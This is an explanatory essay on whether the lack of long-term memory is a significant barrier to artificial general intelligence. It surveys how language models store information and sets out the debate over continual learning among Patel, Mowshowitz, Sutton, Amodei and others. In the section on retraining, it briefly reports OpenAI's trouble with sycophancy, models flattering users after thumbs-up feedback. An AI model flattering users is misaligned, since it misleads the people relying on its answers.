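# Is the lack of long-term memory a significant barrier to artificial general intelligence?

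## What do language models remember, and what would make memory a barrier?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents, which carry out longer jobs by calling tools, running code and reading the results. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches a capable adult across the range of cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about what today's models still lack by that standard, but a common answer is long-term memory, the ability to keep what a system learned in one session and use it in later ones.

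A language model has several kinds of memory, and they behave very differently once a conversation ends. The answer above can sound odd to anyone who has seen a chatbot summarise obscure history or follow an argument across a long document, because both seem to require plenty of memory.

### One fact, from Monday to Tuesday

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. When the prediction is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, to make the right token more likely. The model's later abilities, such as conjugating French verbs or doing double-entry bookkeeping, are stored in these weights, which are fixed when training ends. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment,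 Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Companies do release updated versions, but between updates the model learns nothing from the people who use it.

Suppose that on Monday a bookkeeper types into a chat that one of her clients, a bakery, wants its monthly report on two pages and without charts. Her sentence becomes a couple of dozen tokens in the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. Her message doesn't change the model's weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a memory-less function, *f*(*p*) → *a*. The model takes a prompt, returns an answer, and keeps nothing between calls.

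A model can follow a conversation because the harness, which is the software around the model that runs its tools and decides what enters its context window, resends the whole exchange with each new message. If the bookkeeper's first message is *p*₁ and the reply is *a*₁, then when she sends her second message *p*₂, the model receives all three as a single input and computes *a*₂ = *f*(*p*₁, *a*₁, *p*₂). The third reply is *f*(*p*₁, *a*₁, *p*₂, *a*₂, *p*₃), and so on. By the afternoon, the model has processed the bakery's preference dozens of times, each time from scratch.

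Within the session this works well. If she also pastes in two of the bakery's old reports, the next one will probably come out in the same layout. Researchers call this in-context learning: picking up a task or fact from the text in the context window, with no change to the weights. And the window can be large. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on this gap, equates 128,000 tokens with a 300-page book, and some windows now run past a million tokens. (How well models use that much text is a separate matter.)

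Then she closes the chat, and the harness stops sending Monday's text to the model. The model loses nothing, because it never stored any of that text. On Tuesday she opens a new session, asks for the bakery's report, and gets five pages with charts.

External memory is a store of notes outside the model that can carry information from one session to the next. Many chatbots now have a memory feature, and coding agents often keep files of instructions that the harness loads at the start of each session. On Monday the harness might save the line "Bakery: two pages, no charts", and on Tuesday it might find that line and put it into the context window ahead of the bookkeeper's request. The model's weights are the same as before, although to the bookkeeper it looks as though the model remembered. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likewise classes ChatGPT's recall of a user's name as looking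 up information in context. A user can correct or delete a bad note, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad pattern from the weights. However, a note is only useful if the harness retrieves it at the right moment.

| Where | What it holds | When it changes | The bakery's preference on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Language, general knowledge and skills from training | When the developer trains a new version | Absent |
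| Context window | The text of the current session | With every message | Absent until someone supplies it again |
| External memory | Notes, files and databases outside the model | Whenever a user, the model or the harness writes to it | Present, if the harness saved it on Monday and finds it again |

The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) makes the same division, calling the parts parametric, working and explicit external memory. Ordinary systems have no automatic way to move information from the context window into the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the result to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories and can follow a conversation but forms no lasting new memories. Training the model further as new material arrives could address this, but Van Duijn and colleagues judge it too slow for most applications. It also risks catastrophic forgetting,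 in which a neural network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new.

### Knowing a fact and getting better at a job

The bakery's preference is easy to store because it fits in one line of text. An event takes more text to record. Suppose the bakery's owner formed the preference after she showed an earlier report to her bank manager, who misread a chart. A log can record that too, and it is more useful than the rule alone, because anyone who reads it can work out that a chart for the owner's own use might be fine.

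Surveys of agent memory take their vocabulary from psychology. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) distinguishes semantic memory (what is known), episodic memory (what happened) and procedural memory (how to act). *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles customer returns. Each request leaves an episodic record. After hundreds of requests, the agent might form a semantic memory, such as the rule that customers who received damaged items within seven days qualify for express replacement. Its procedural memory is a stored script for processing a return, and the context window holds the current case.

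Drawing a general rule from hundreds of returns is hard because they fit many rules, most of which are useless or wrong. Perhaps, for example, all the damage came from one warehouse in one bad week. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* says the hard question is when a record of particular cases should turn into general knowledge. Storage doesn't answer it, because an agent could keep a perfect log of every return it handled and get no better at the job.

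After a year and forty clients, the bookkeeper drafts reports that rarely come back for correction. This is partly because she knows facts about those clients, such as which charts a bakery prefers, and a text file can clearly hold those. But she is also better with her forty-first client, about whom she has no notes, because she has a sense of what small food businesses tend to need and which odd-looking figures deserve a phone call. The dispute about memory and AGI is mostly about this second kind of improvement. It is much less clear whether any number of text files can add up to a year's experience.

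The Oxford initiative imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that makes the same mistake on a team's code even after the team has corrected it a hundred times. A note would probably prevent that mistake if it recurred in the same form. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the opening essay of a series on the subject, gives a harder example. Human AI researchers improve by repeating the whole research process and drawing general lessons from what worked. AI agents collectively accumulate research experience much faster than any one person, but according to the essay, nothing has so far made them as good at research from start to finish as capable humans become after years of practice. This is decent evidence that experience isn't turning into skill, but weaker evidence that memory is the reason, because an agent that reasoned badly about its results would draw the wrong lessons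 however well it remembered them.

The missing ability is usually called continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience during use, without losing earlier abilities. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* defines it by degree, so that an agent is a better continual learner the more steadily it takes on lasting updates while in use, the more efficiently it gains useful knowledge and skills from them, and the less it loses of what it could already do. The updates can change notes, tools or the harness as well as the weights, so a coding agent's instruction file already counts as an early form. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changes to the weights, and by that usage a memory feature doesn't count. People can therefore agree on how current systems work and still disagree about whether they learn continually. The wider usage suits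 the question about AGI better because it leaves open which mechanism will provide the ability.

### A mind or a worker

"AGI" is also ambiguous, and its definition matters here. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. The paper measures the capabilities of a mind, so it leaves out motor skills. It also leaves out economic value, noting that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Its framework divides a mind into ten broad abilities, including long-term memory storage. One test of that ability, which closely resembles the bakery case, is whether the system can attach a preference or correction to the right context and keep applying it, unprompted, over time.

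The other sense is about work. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's newer statement of principles puts less emphasis on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but the Charter's definition is still a convenient statement of the idea. If we limit it to work that doesn't require a body, it describes a system that can do most paid cognitive work.

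Under the first definition, AGI needs long-term memory because the definition includes it. A person or machine that retained nothing from one day to the next would fail that part of the test. People can still disagree about whether external storage, such as a notebook, counts as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly think it doesn't. They describe heavy reliance on long contexts and on searching external documents as "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area compensates for a missing ability in another. A reader who thinks a person with a good diary remembers perfectly well would probably score such a system higher than they do.

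Someone who hires a system to do paid work cares whether it produces what they asked for, such as a two-page report without charts. Whether missing memory is a barrier therefore depends on which jobs make up "most" cognitive work and how much each relies on accumulated experience. Clients can fully explain many paid tasks in a brief, such as translating a contract or finding out why a test fails. Other work is valuable mainly because the person doing it has known the client or the codebase for years. Employers can also make jobs less dependent on experience by writing more down and dividing the work into shorter tasks, and they would have a strong incentive to do so if the worker were cheap and otherwise excellent.

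So a system with no lasting memory could fall short of AGI, if AGI is defined as a kind of mind, and still do most paid cognitive work. Another system might pass a memory test by recalling stories after a delay and keeping track of people's preferences, but learn a trade too slowly for anyone to employ it.

### Needed, hard to supply, or the binding limit

People who call memory a barrier to AGI may mean that AGI needs long-term memory, that long-term memory is hard to supply, or that memory is the main bottleneck now. The third claim means that fixing memory alone would improve performance more than fixing any other single limitation. These claims are easy to confuse because each sounds like a reason to expect AGI later.

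Memory can be necessary for a task without being the binding limit on performance. Suppose a client accepts a report only if the system has the client's requirements right, which depends on memory, and has also reasoned correctly about the accounts. If the system gets the requirements right 80% of the time and the reasoning right 50% of the time, and the two are independent, then 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of its reports pass. Perfect memory would raise that to 50%, and perfect reasoning would raise it to 80%. Reasoning is therefore the binding limit here, even though a system that never had the requirements right would never produce an acceptable report.

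If a new model gets the reasoning right 95% of the time and memory stays at 80%, the share of acceptable reports rises to 76%. Perfecting the reasoning would then add only four percentage points, while perfecting the memory would add nineteen. Memory is now the bigger limit, though it hasn't gotten worse. These figures don't show how hard it would be to improve memory. That might take a few days' work on a better notes file or ten years of research.

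Real jobs aren't this neat, but claims about what most limits a system still go out of date, sometimes within a single generation of models. And even if a system has almost no long-term memory, memory may not be its main limit, because that depends on how good everything else is.

Published positions combine these claims in different ways. Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term storage "perhaps the most significant bottleneck", which is a stronger claim than that AGI requires it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* treats memory as a central missing piece but is hopeful about supplying it, arguing that AGI may be closer than people expect if recent methods for updating weights during use scale up and no other major obstacle appears. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* treats continual learning as important but argues that major advances in AI may not require any breakthrough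 in it.

*Perspectives on Continual Learning*, a very small survey from the same series, shows that people's forecasts about whether continual learning is needed can differ from their forecasts about whether it is hard to supply. Five of seven respondents put the chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years below 50%, but four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AIs (roughly, systems powerful enough to remake the economy) will be continual learners. With so few answers, the exact split means little. Respondents may also expect the first such systems to learn continually without thinking that they must, since developers might add the ability just because customers will pay for it.

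## Why do some researchers think memory is the main missing piece?

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, brought this view to a wide audience with a June essay on why he expected AGI later than many of his guests did. He called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers consider it a big roadblock to general-purpose AI, perhaps the biggest, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel.

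### A worker nobody can coach

Patel's argument starts from the more than one hundred hours he spent building small language-model tools to help produce his podcast. The tools tidied transcripts, picked out clips to post and drafted essays with him one passage at a time. These are short, text-only tasks that ought to suit language models, but he rated the models five out of ten at them.

A new human editor might well have started out worse than an AI model. But Patel's editors became extremely good because they noticed for themselves what worked with the audience and kept adjusting how they did the job. Patel thinks this ability to learn on the job matters more than raw intelligence. In his view, workers are useful because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

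Patel couldn't coach a model this way. He could rewrite its instructions, but in his experience that produced nothing close to the improvement he saw in people. A developer could also train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. But someone would have to build a practice environment and a scoring rule for each part of the job, which his editors never needed. So models do many parts of a job passably but never take over the whole job. Patel still paid a person to rewrite transcripts, though Claude 4 Opus could technically do it. He guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

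Improvement could matter more than the starting level. Suppose a model does a job at 7 out of 10 indefinitely, while a new hire starts at 4 and gains half a point a month until she reaches 9. She catches up after six months and is ahead from then on. Developers keep raising the 7 by releasing better models, but the added knowledge is general and includes nothing new about Patel's audience.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the June essay point by point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. On coaching, he replies that Patel compares a large investment in training people with a tiny one in models. Many employees cost more than they produce for years, and an American doctor first needs college, medical school and a long residency. An employer who spent comparable sums on one specialised model, gave it good tools and had it pass unfamiliar cases to a supervisor would be in a very different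 position from a podcaster adjusting prompts. Mowshowitz also thinks that models would still transform the economy if they never improved beyond their mid-2025 level, because people would reorganise work around what the models could do.

Patel later wrote a good response to the point about cost, although he doesn't address it to Zvi. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel objects that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task there. A person learns each of these tasks from a short explanation.

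Patel and Zvi each seem right about different jobs. A $200,000 custom pipeline would make no sense for one laboratory, but ten thousand laboratories that prepare slides identically could share it for $20 each. Zvi's approach therefore suits work that many people do in the same way, while Patel's worry applies to work that is peculiar to one workplace. Neither has measured how much white-collar work is of the second kind.

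### Learning the saxophone from notes

Patel's best-known illustration is about learning the saxophone. A child learns by blowing into it, hearing the result and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each student away at the first mistake and gives notes on what went wrong to the next student, who has never held the instrument. However good the notes become, no student will be able to play Charlie Parker from them. Patel thinks users are in this teacher's position because they can teach a model only through written instructions.

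Zvi isn't sure the method would fail, because the notes could run to millions of tokens, with far more available to look up, and the teacher could send in the same student in the same mental state as often as she liked. He also says that with enough iterations he could write a program that makes a robot play essentially perfectly. That would solve the practical problem, and it would count as a lasting update under the wider definition of continual learning, since the program survives the session. But someone would have to write the program, which is very different from coaching a student.

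One weakness of Patel's example, which Zvi doesn't mention, is that the students are beginners, whereas a language model can already write, program and summarise. The model is more like a professional saxophonist who joins a different band every night and can do a lot with a page of notes on how that night's bandleader likes the ballads played.

Patel's experience with essays is consistent with this. Early in a session, the model's suggestions were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed the model his version, it began to make good ones, but his next session started from nothing. Zvi calls this a "Skill Issue" because Patel could collect examples of his rewriting and put them into the context window at the start. This is probably Zvi's strongest reply, since the examples would show the model his style without anyone having to describe it. Patel would still have to choose the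 examples, whereas a human assistant would have learned from them as they came up.

The same thing happens with compaction, where the harness replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because the reason for it wasn't in the summary. Zvi has had the same problem. He suggests putting the reason in a code comment, where the model will see it before changing anything, though he says he doesn't know whether that works yet. It should help when someone can tell in advance which reasons will matter.

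### A slower version of the claim

In June, Patel expected a "huge discontinuity" in the value of AI once someone solved continual learning. He thought copies of one model could do every kind of job and pool what they learned, which might amount to superintelligence without further algorithmic advances. He expected a broken early version first. He gave even odds that an AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that one would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. Zvi found his reasons for pessimism unpersuasive and was inclined to bet that both would happen sooner.

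In his second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel no longer predicted a sudden jump. He expected continual learning to develop gradually, as in-context learning has. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that models could learn from examples in a prompt, and developers are still improving that ability. Patel expected some company to release something in 2026 that it would call continual learning, and thought that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. His earlier date of 2032 falls inside that range, so he changed his view of how progress would happen much more than his view of when.

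Gradual progress also makes a runaway winner less likely, because competitors would see how the first version worked and copy it. The longer version of the essay that Grilo (2026) reposted in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives diminishing returns as another reason. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot on the job, but the millionth would probably discover little that the others had missed.

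The December essay adds an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. They pay suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel reasons that this would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job. He accepts that it is efficient to teach common tools once, for all copies, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to the company. The spending is good evidence that models can't yet learn such things for themselves. It is weaker evidence about how long that will last, because a company with customers this year will train Excel skills now even if it expects a better method in two years.

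Patel treats continual learning as the main limit at present, but he concedes that removing it will probably expose another. He expects that by 2030 developers will have made significant progress on continual learning and still not have automated all knowledge work. At that point, he says, he'll be pointing to other things that AGI needs.

### Sutton's case from experience

Patel mainly wants a better editor, while Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of intelligence. Sutton describes intelligence in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* as the ability to achieve goals. An agent receives a stream of sensations and rewards, acts, and sees what follows. Its knowledge consists of predictions about that stream, so it can check them against what happens next and correct the ones that fail.

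This works even when the final reward is far off. A chess player who got feedback only at the end of each game would learn very slowly. But she can keep a running estimate of her chances, and if taking a rook raises it from 50% to 65%, the increase immediately reinforces the move. Sutton thinks a company founder gets through ten years without a payout in much the same way.

Sutton thinks language models learned from the wrong material. Their training text contains what people said in various situations, and after training, the outcomes of what the models do don't change their weights. Patel objected that a model solving a math problem often notices that an approach has failed and tries another. This didn't persuade Sutton, who counts only a lasting change as learning.

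He explains the need for such adjustment with the "big world hypothesis". The world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. No training can cover everything in advance, so each agent has to keep adjusting its rough picture of the world to fit the small part it is in, including the people it works with and their preferences. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objects even to the phrase "continual learning", because he considers all learning continual. Khurram Javed, his former student, accepts that context can carry some of what an agent learns but insists that the weights must change too. He points to people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but they relearn over two or three years by watching their feet.

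The big world hypothesis is a strong argument that a general worker must keep learning after deployment, but a weaker one about where that learning has to be stored. A file on how the bakery likes its reports also contains knowledge of one small part of the world, learned on the job. Javed's patients are a better argument for changing weights, because no set of notes would get them walking. How useful notes are for a job therefore depends on how much of the job resembles relearning to walk.

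Sutton and Patel also disagree about the remedy. Patel thinks learning from experience could be built on top of language models. Sutton grants that this is possible in principle, but says that researchers who start from human knowledge become attached to it and lose to people whose methods learn from experience and scale with computation. He bases this argument on the history of AI, though he admits that part of that history, the success of neural networks at language, surprised him. He and Javed think catastrophic forgetting can be cured. They also have a commercial interest in the answer, because they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build the kind of agents they describe.

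### Observation, action and control

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what such a learner might need. It says that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*". When a model copes badly with new conditions, engineers have to notice the problem, collect suitable data, choose a training method and produce a new version. A toddler with a new toy, by contrast, decides for herself whether to watch another child, try something or ask for help.

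Dupoux and colleagues divide the missing ability among three systems. System A learns from observation by adjusting itself to predict the parts of the data it hasn't seen. Infants do something similar between six and twelve months, when they get better at hearing the sounds of their own language and worse at hearing foreign ones. Language models also learn this way in the first stage of training, when they predict the next token. System A handles huge amounts of data well, but it has no way to select the data it needs and has trouble distinguishing causes from coincidences.

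System B learns from action, as a child does when learning to walk. In the paper's notation it looks for a policy *π*, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises

*J*(*π*) = E[ Σₜ *γ*ᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ],

where *r* is the reward for taking action *a*ₜ in situation *s*ₜ, *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over what might happen. System B can find solutions that nobody has shown it, but it often needs an enormous number of attempts. The two can help each other. A's predictions let B rule out many actions without trying them, and B's actions produce more informative data for A.

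System M controls the learning without processing the raw data itself. It monitors signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, and uses them to select which inputs to learn from, when to explore and when to replay old experiences from an episodic memory. In an automated version of the bookkeeper, M might detect that reports for food businesses keep coming back with corrections, retrieve those cases, and train A and B on them until the corrections stop. In an ordinary company today, an engineer would have to do this work.

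In this design, stored experience would be of little use without another component to decide what to learn from it. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, similarly told the publication Transformer that a system that learned like a person would have to gather its own training data from new experience, work out what problem it was facing and add what it learned without overwriting what it already knew.

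Dupoux and colleagues name three roadblocks to building such a system. Researchers study the different kinds of learning in separate fields, human experts do the work that M would have to do, and nobody has an effective way to build the parts together at scale, partly because each part depends on the others to get started. They propose a method modeled on evolution, with two loops. In the inner loop, A and B learn throughout a simulated life while M stays fixed. In the outer loop, a second process scores the whole life and adjusts the starting design. Since each life gives the outer loop only one data point, the method might require millions of simulated lives.

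The paper is a blueprint and reports no experiments. It says fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are probably decades away, much longer than Patel's five to ten years. But it aims for a more ambitious system, one that could learn a language or a physical skill from raw experience. An AI video editor might need much less. The comparison with children shows what current models can't do, but it doesn't establish that most paid cognitive work requires all of those abilities.

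### Revenue as a test

Patel's December essay also makes an economic argument that people can partly check. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he reasons that firms would gladly spend trillions on an AI with human abilities. AI companies earned far less, and he concluded that their models lacked the necessary abilities. Some observers instead attribute the modest use of AI outside programming to firms always adopting new technology slowly, an explanation Patel calls "cope". He argues that firms hire people all the time, and that an AI with human abilities would be easier to take on because it could read a company's files in minutes and managers could copy one that had already proved itself.

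Patel expects AI revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, along with significant progress on continual learning. If AI companies reached $200 billion a year well before then, with models whose weights still stayed fixed during use, it would suggest that they can earn a great deal from models that don't learn the way an employee does. That would count against a strong version of his claim, in which firms would find little use for such models. But $200 billion is only 1% of the $20 trillion paid in wages, so it would leave open whether AI companies can earn trillions from them.

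Surveys of the customers would also be hard to interpret. Suppose more firms adopted AI each year while the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed the same. This is roughly what would happen if Patel were right, because firms would try the technology but struggle to turn it into finished work. But unreliable reasoning would produce the same pattern, and so would slow reorganisation, which he dismisses too quickly. The share would also be a crude measure, because it would stay flat even if the effect doubled at every firm that reported one.

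A better test would compare jobs that differ in how much of their context is already written down. Programming seems to support Patel. Much of what a programmer needs to know about a project is in its files, and Transformer describes language models as having taken over software engineering, while Patel finds them much less useful elsewhere. But developers can also check code automatically by running it, which makes programming one of the easiest skills to train, so the models might have done best there even if memory had never been the problem.

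## Why do others think memory is a minor obstacle?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks programming counts against Patel's view. A new programmer might need six months to learn a company's code, whereas a model reads the code into its context window and starts work. In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei*, he said that some Anthropic engineers no longer write any code. He added that people's main complaints about Claude Code don't include its lack of a year's experience at the company.

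His remarks, together with those of others who share his view, amount to roughly this argument:

1. People can write down most of what a job teaches, or put it into the context window in some other form.
2. Models learn well from what is in the context window.
3. Developers release new models often, and can train each one on what earlier models met in use.
4. Closing the remaining gap takes engineering, not the discovery of an unknown principle.

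Therefore, the lack of long-term memory will not hold AGI back for long.

Amodei comes closest to holding all four premises. He avoids the term AGI and talks of a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use a computer as office workers do. He thinks broad training plus in-context learning may be enough to produce such systems, though he isn't sure. He also sees a good chance that Anthropic will solve continual learning within a year or two. So he has two separate answers to Patel: AI may not need continual learning, and developers will probably supply it soon even if it does.

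In Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025), Amodei imagines ten million Nobel-winning biologists who can't read new textbooks or absorb any new information. He thinks they would still make a lot of breakthroughs. This is a good argument that models without memory could have a large effect on the world. It is a weaker argument that such models would be AGI, because people who couldn't absorb anything new would fail at many jobs that an ordinary adult can do.

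### Writing a job down

The forum post *When Memories Get Good* supposes that nobody makes a major breakthrough in updating a model's weights during use. Models would instead rely on long contexts, high-quality summaries and detailed documentation. The bookkeeper's model, for example, might be given a year of correspondence, a summary of each client and a manual on how the firm does things. The post describes its method for training models to work this way as an untested sketch.

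An obvious objection is that experienced people have tacit knowledge, which they use but can't put into words. The bookkeeper may be unable to explain why a figure looks odd, and the biologist whom Patel met at dinner would struggle to write a rule for recognising macrophages. *Why We Need Continual Learning*, an essay in favour of updating weights, accepts that in-context learning works when the answer already exists somewhere, at least in pieces, but questions whether this is enough for tacit knowledge, for security work against an opponent, or for real discoveries such as new mathematics. Tacit knowledge is now a more serious difficulty than mathematics, because mathematicians were already reporting in late 2025 that GPT-5.2 had changed how they worked on proofs, according to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*.

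The best reply is that people can often show what they can't describe. Amodei remembers giving an early language model a list of house prices and floor areas. Without being told a rule, the model continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the numbers, though not very well. The biologist could similarly supply a few hundred slides she had sorted herself. People also learn less by silent absorption than the objection implies. In Patel's May 2025 interview with two Anthropic researchers, Trenton Bricken mentioned weekly meetings with a manager as one source of frequent feedback. He also pointed out that someone opening Photoshop for the first time would probably watch a demonstration.

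But showing an AI how to do a job only works if the job leaves examples behind. Patel asked Amodei when an AI would match a video editor who had worked with him for six months. Amodei replied that it would study Patel's old interviews, the reactions on Twitter and the history of edits, and would ask Patel and his staff questions. He said one remaining obstacle was using a computer reliably, and recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months. The history of edits would show which clips the editor chose, but probably not which ones she considered and dropped, or why. An employer could record more of this, but doing so would be tedious for everyone involved.

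Patel objected that programming is unusual because the codebase acts as an external memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei replied that Patel was conceding the point, because if a model gets from reading the code what a person needs six months to learn, the context window has replaced learning on the job. Amodei is right that this can happen in programming, but he didn't address how common such jobs are. The short list of complaints about Claude Code is also weak evidence, because many of the engineers who use it have been at their companies for years and can fill in what it's missing, perhaps without noticing.

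### Rereading a year of work every morning

If a job can be written down, the notes might be a close enough substitute for experience, though this isn't obvious. The argument for it starts with reading speed. Suppose a job produces 30,000 tokens a day of messages, documents and corrections. After 250 working days, the record is 7.5 million tokens long, or about 5.6 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 375 hours to reread it all, so she has to rely on memory. A model with a large enough context window could read the whole record before each task.

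Current windows aren't quite that large. According to Transformer, the biggest hold one to two million tokens, which at this rate is about seven to thirteen weeks of work, and summaries would have to cover the rest. Amodei told Big Technology Podcast that, leaving aside the cost of running it, he sees no reason why developers couldn't build a window of 100 million words, roughly what he thinks a person hears in a lifetime. He expects this to fill many, but not all, of the gaps that continual learning would fill.

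Amodei rates in-context learning lower than the second premise might suggest. He places the ways people acquire abilities on a scale from evolution, through long-term and short-term learning, to immediate reaction. He suggests that training a model falls between evolution and human learning, which is why it needs so much data, and that in-context learning falls between long-term and short-term human learning. He calls in-context learning similar to learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He hopes training will make models so broadly capable that this weaker kind of learning is all they need in addition.

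Critics doubt that in-context learning can produce an expert's integrated knowledge, the kind that helps a bookkeeper with her forty-first client without rereading the other forty files. *Why We Need Continual Learning* argues that real learning requires compression, such as turning hundreds of cases into one general understanding. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin of Engram similarly argues that models' grasp of new and changing contexts has replaced raw intelligence as the bottleneck to making them more useful. She wants to train knowledge of those contexts into the weights. Engram is working on this, so it has a commercial stake in her claim.

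The comparison with a pile of notes slightly understates what a model can do, because a model can draw on all the text in its window whenever it produces a token, while a person can read only one page at a time. In that respect, the text is more like something the person already has in mind. Still, having forty files in mind isn't the same as having learned from them. In each new session, the model would have to infer again what small food businesses have in common, whereas the bookkeeper worked it out gradually and saw which of her guesses failed. The model could write down its conclusions for next time, but the notes would have to capture judgment like hers, which raises the problem of tacit knowledge again.

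Patel told Amodei that users report worse results when contexts get very long. Amodei blamed this partly on developers training models on short contexts and then serving them with longer ones, and he called the decline an engineering problem. He may well be right, but he offered no measurements from Anthropic to support the claim.

### Retraining instead of remembering

Developers can also teach the next model what the current one can't learn. Suppose thousands of bookkeepers keep deleting charts from reports for small shops. The developer notices the pattern, builds training tasks that reward plainer reports, and releases a model that leaves the charts out. The product has improved with experience even though no model remembered anything, and every copy gets the improvement at once. Something like this already happens inside Anthropic, where Amodei says programmers use Claude Code every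 day and give the company fast feedback. Developers also release new models quickly. According to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, Google has released four new versions of its Gemini models in recent months.

Sholto Douglas, the other Anthropic researcher in Patel's May 2025 interview, expected models to start learning on the job over the next year or two. He thought this was complex "more from a social dynamics aspect than it is a technical aspect". He suspected that if someone built a feedback loop for Patel's podcast, models would become incredible at whatever Patel wanted. He left open whether text notes would be enough or whether the weights would have to change for each user. Transformer reports that he later predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, which has almost three months left.

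Douglas also explained why records of use are poor training data. Sometimes Claude gets his code 90% right, and he closes the suggestion, copies what he wants and finishes the work himself. A system that learned from his behaviour might count the suggestion as a failure. He said a thumbs-up can also be a terrible training signal, and cited OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy (flattering the user) as an example.

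Another difficulty is that much experience is private. The bakery won't want its accounts in the training data of a model that its competitors use, and its dislike of charts wouldn't help those competitors anyway. The natural reply is that general lessons can go into the next model and private facts into notes. This is probably good enough for the bakery. But it doesn't cover knowledge that is both private and hard to write down, such as an editor's feel for one show's audience, and Patel's argument is mostly about such knowledge.

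A company could instead have its own copy of the weights and train it on its own work. Patel, who still thinks that real continual learning is necessary, discussed these "weight forks" in August 2026. Chips run a model efficiently when they process many requests together with the same weights, and a large company has enough employees and agents to keep a private copy busy. For a single user, Patel says, the computing could be more than a hundred times less efficient, which would rule it out for our bookkeeper. A fork also inherits the limits of the model it came from. Each time the developer releases a better model, the company must either pay to repeat the training or stay behind. Anyone who relies on forks also accepts that the weights need to change, and claims only that changing them will be easy.

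### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say

Leaders at the other big AI companies are more willing than Amodei to call the missing ability essential. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Jakub Pachocki agrees that continual learning is the key and says OpenAI is building it, but he denies that the field is ignoring it or that it requires leaving the current approach. He therefore accepts something like the fourth premise without treating memory as minor.

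Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in December 2025 that the next big breakthrough would be "infinite, perfect memory", according to The Independent. His example was an assistant that remembers every detail of a user's life. Such an assistant would mainly need to store and find facts, not get better at a job.

Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August 2026, disagrees with Amodei more directly. In January he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet". In April, according to StationLM's *How to Build the Future*, he listed continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory as unsolved, and said that AGI would require all of them. But Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he has since shortened his forecast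 for AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3 years. Hassabis seems to think that AGI needs continual learning and that researchers will have it soon. According to the newsletter The AI Corner (2026), he gives even odds on whether the remaining gaps need new ideas, which would give the fourth premise a 50% chance of being true.

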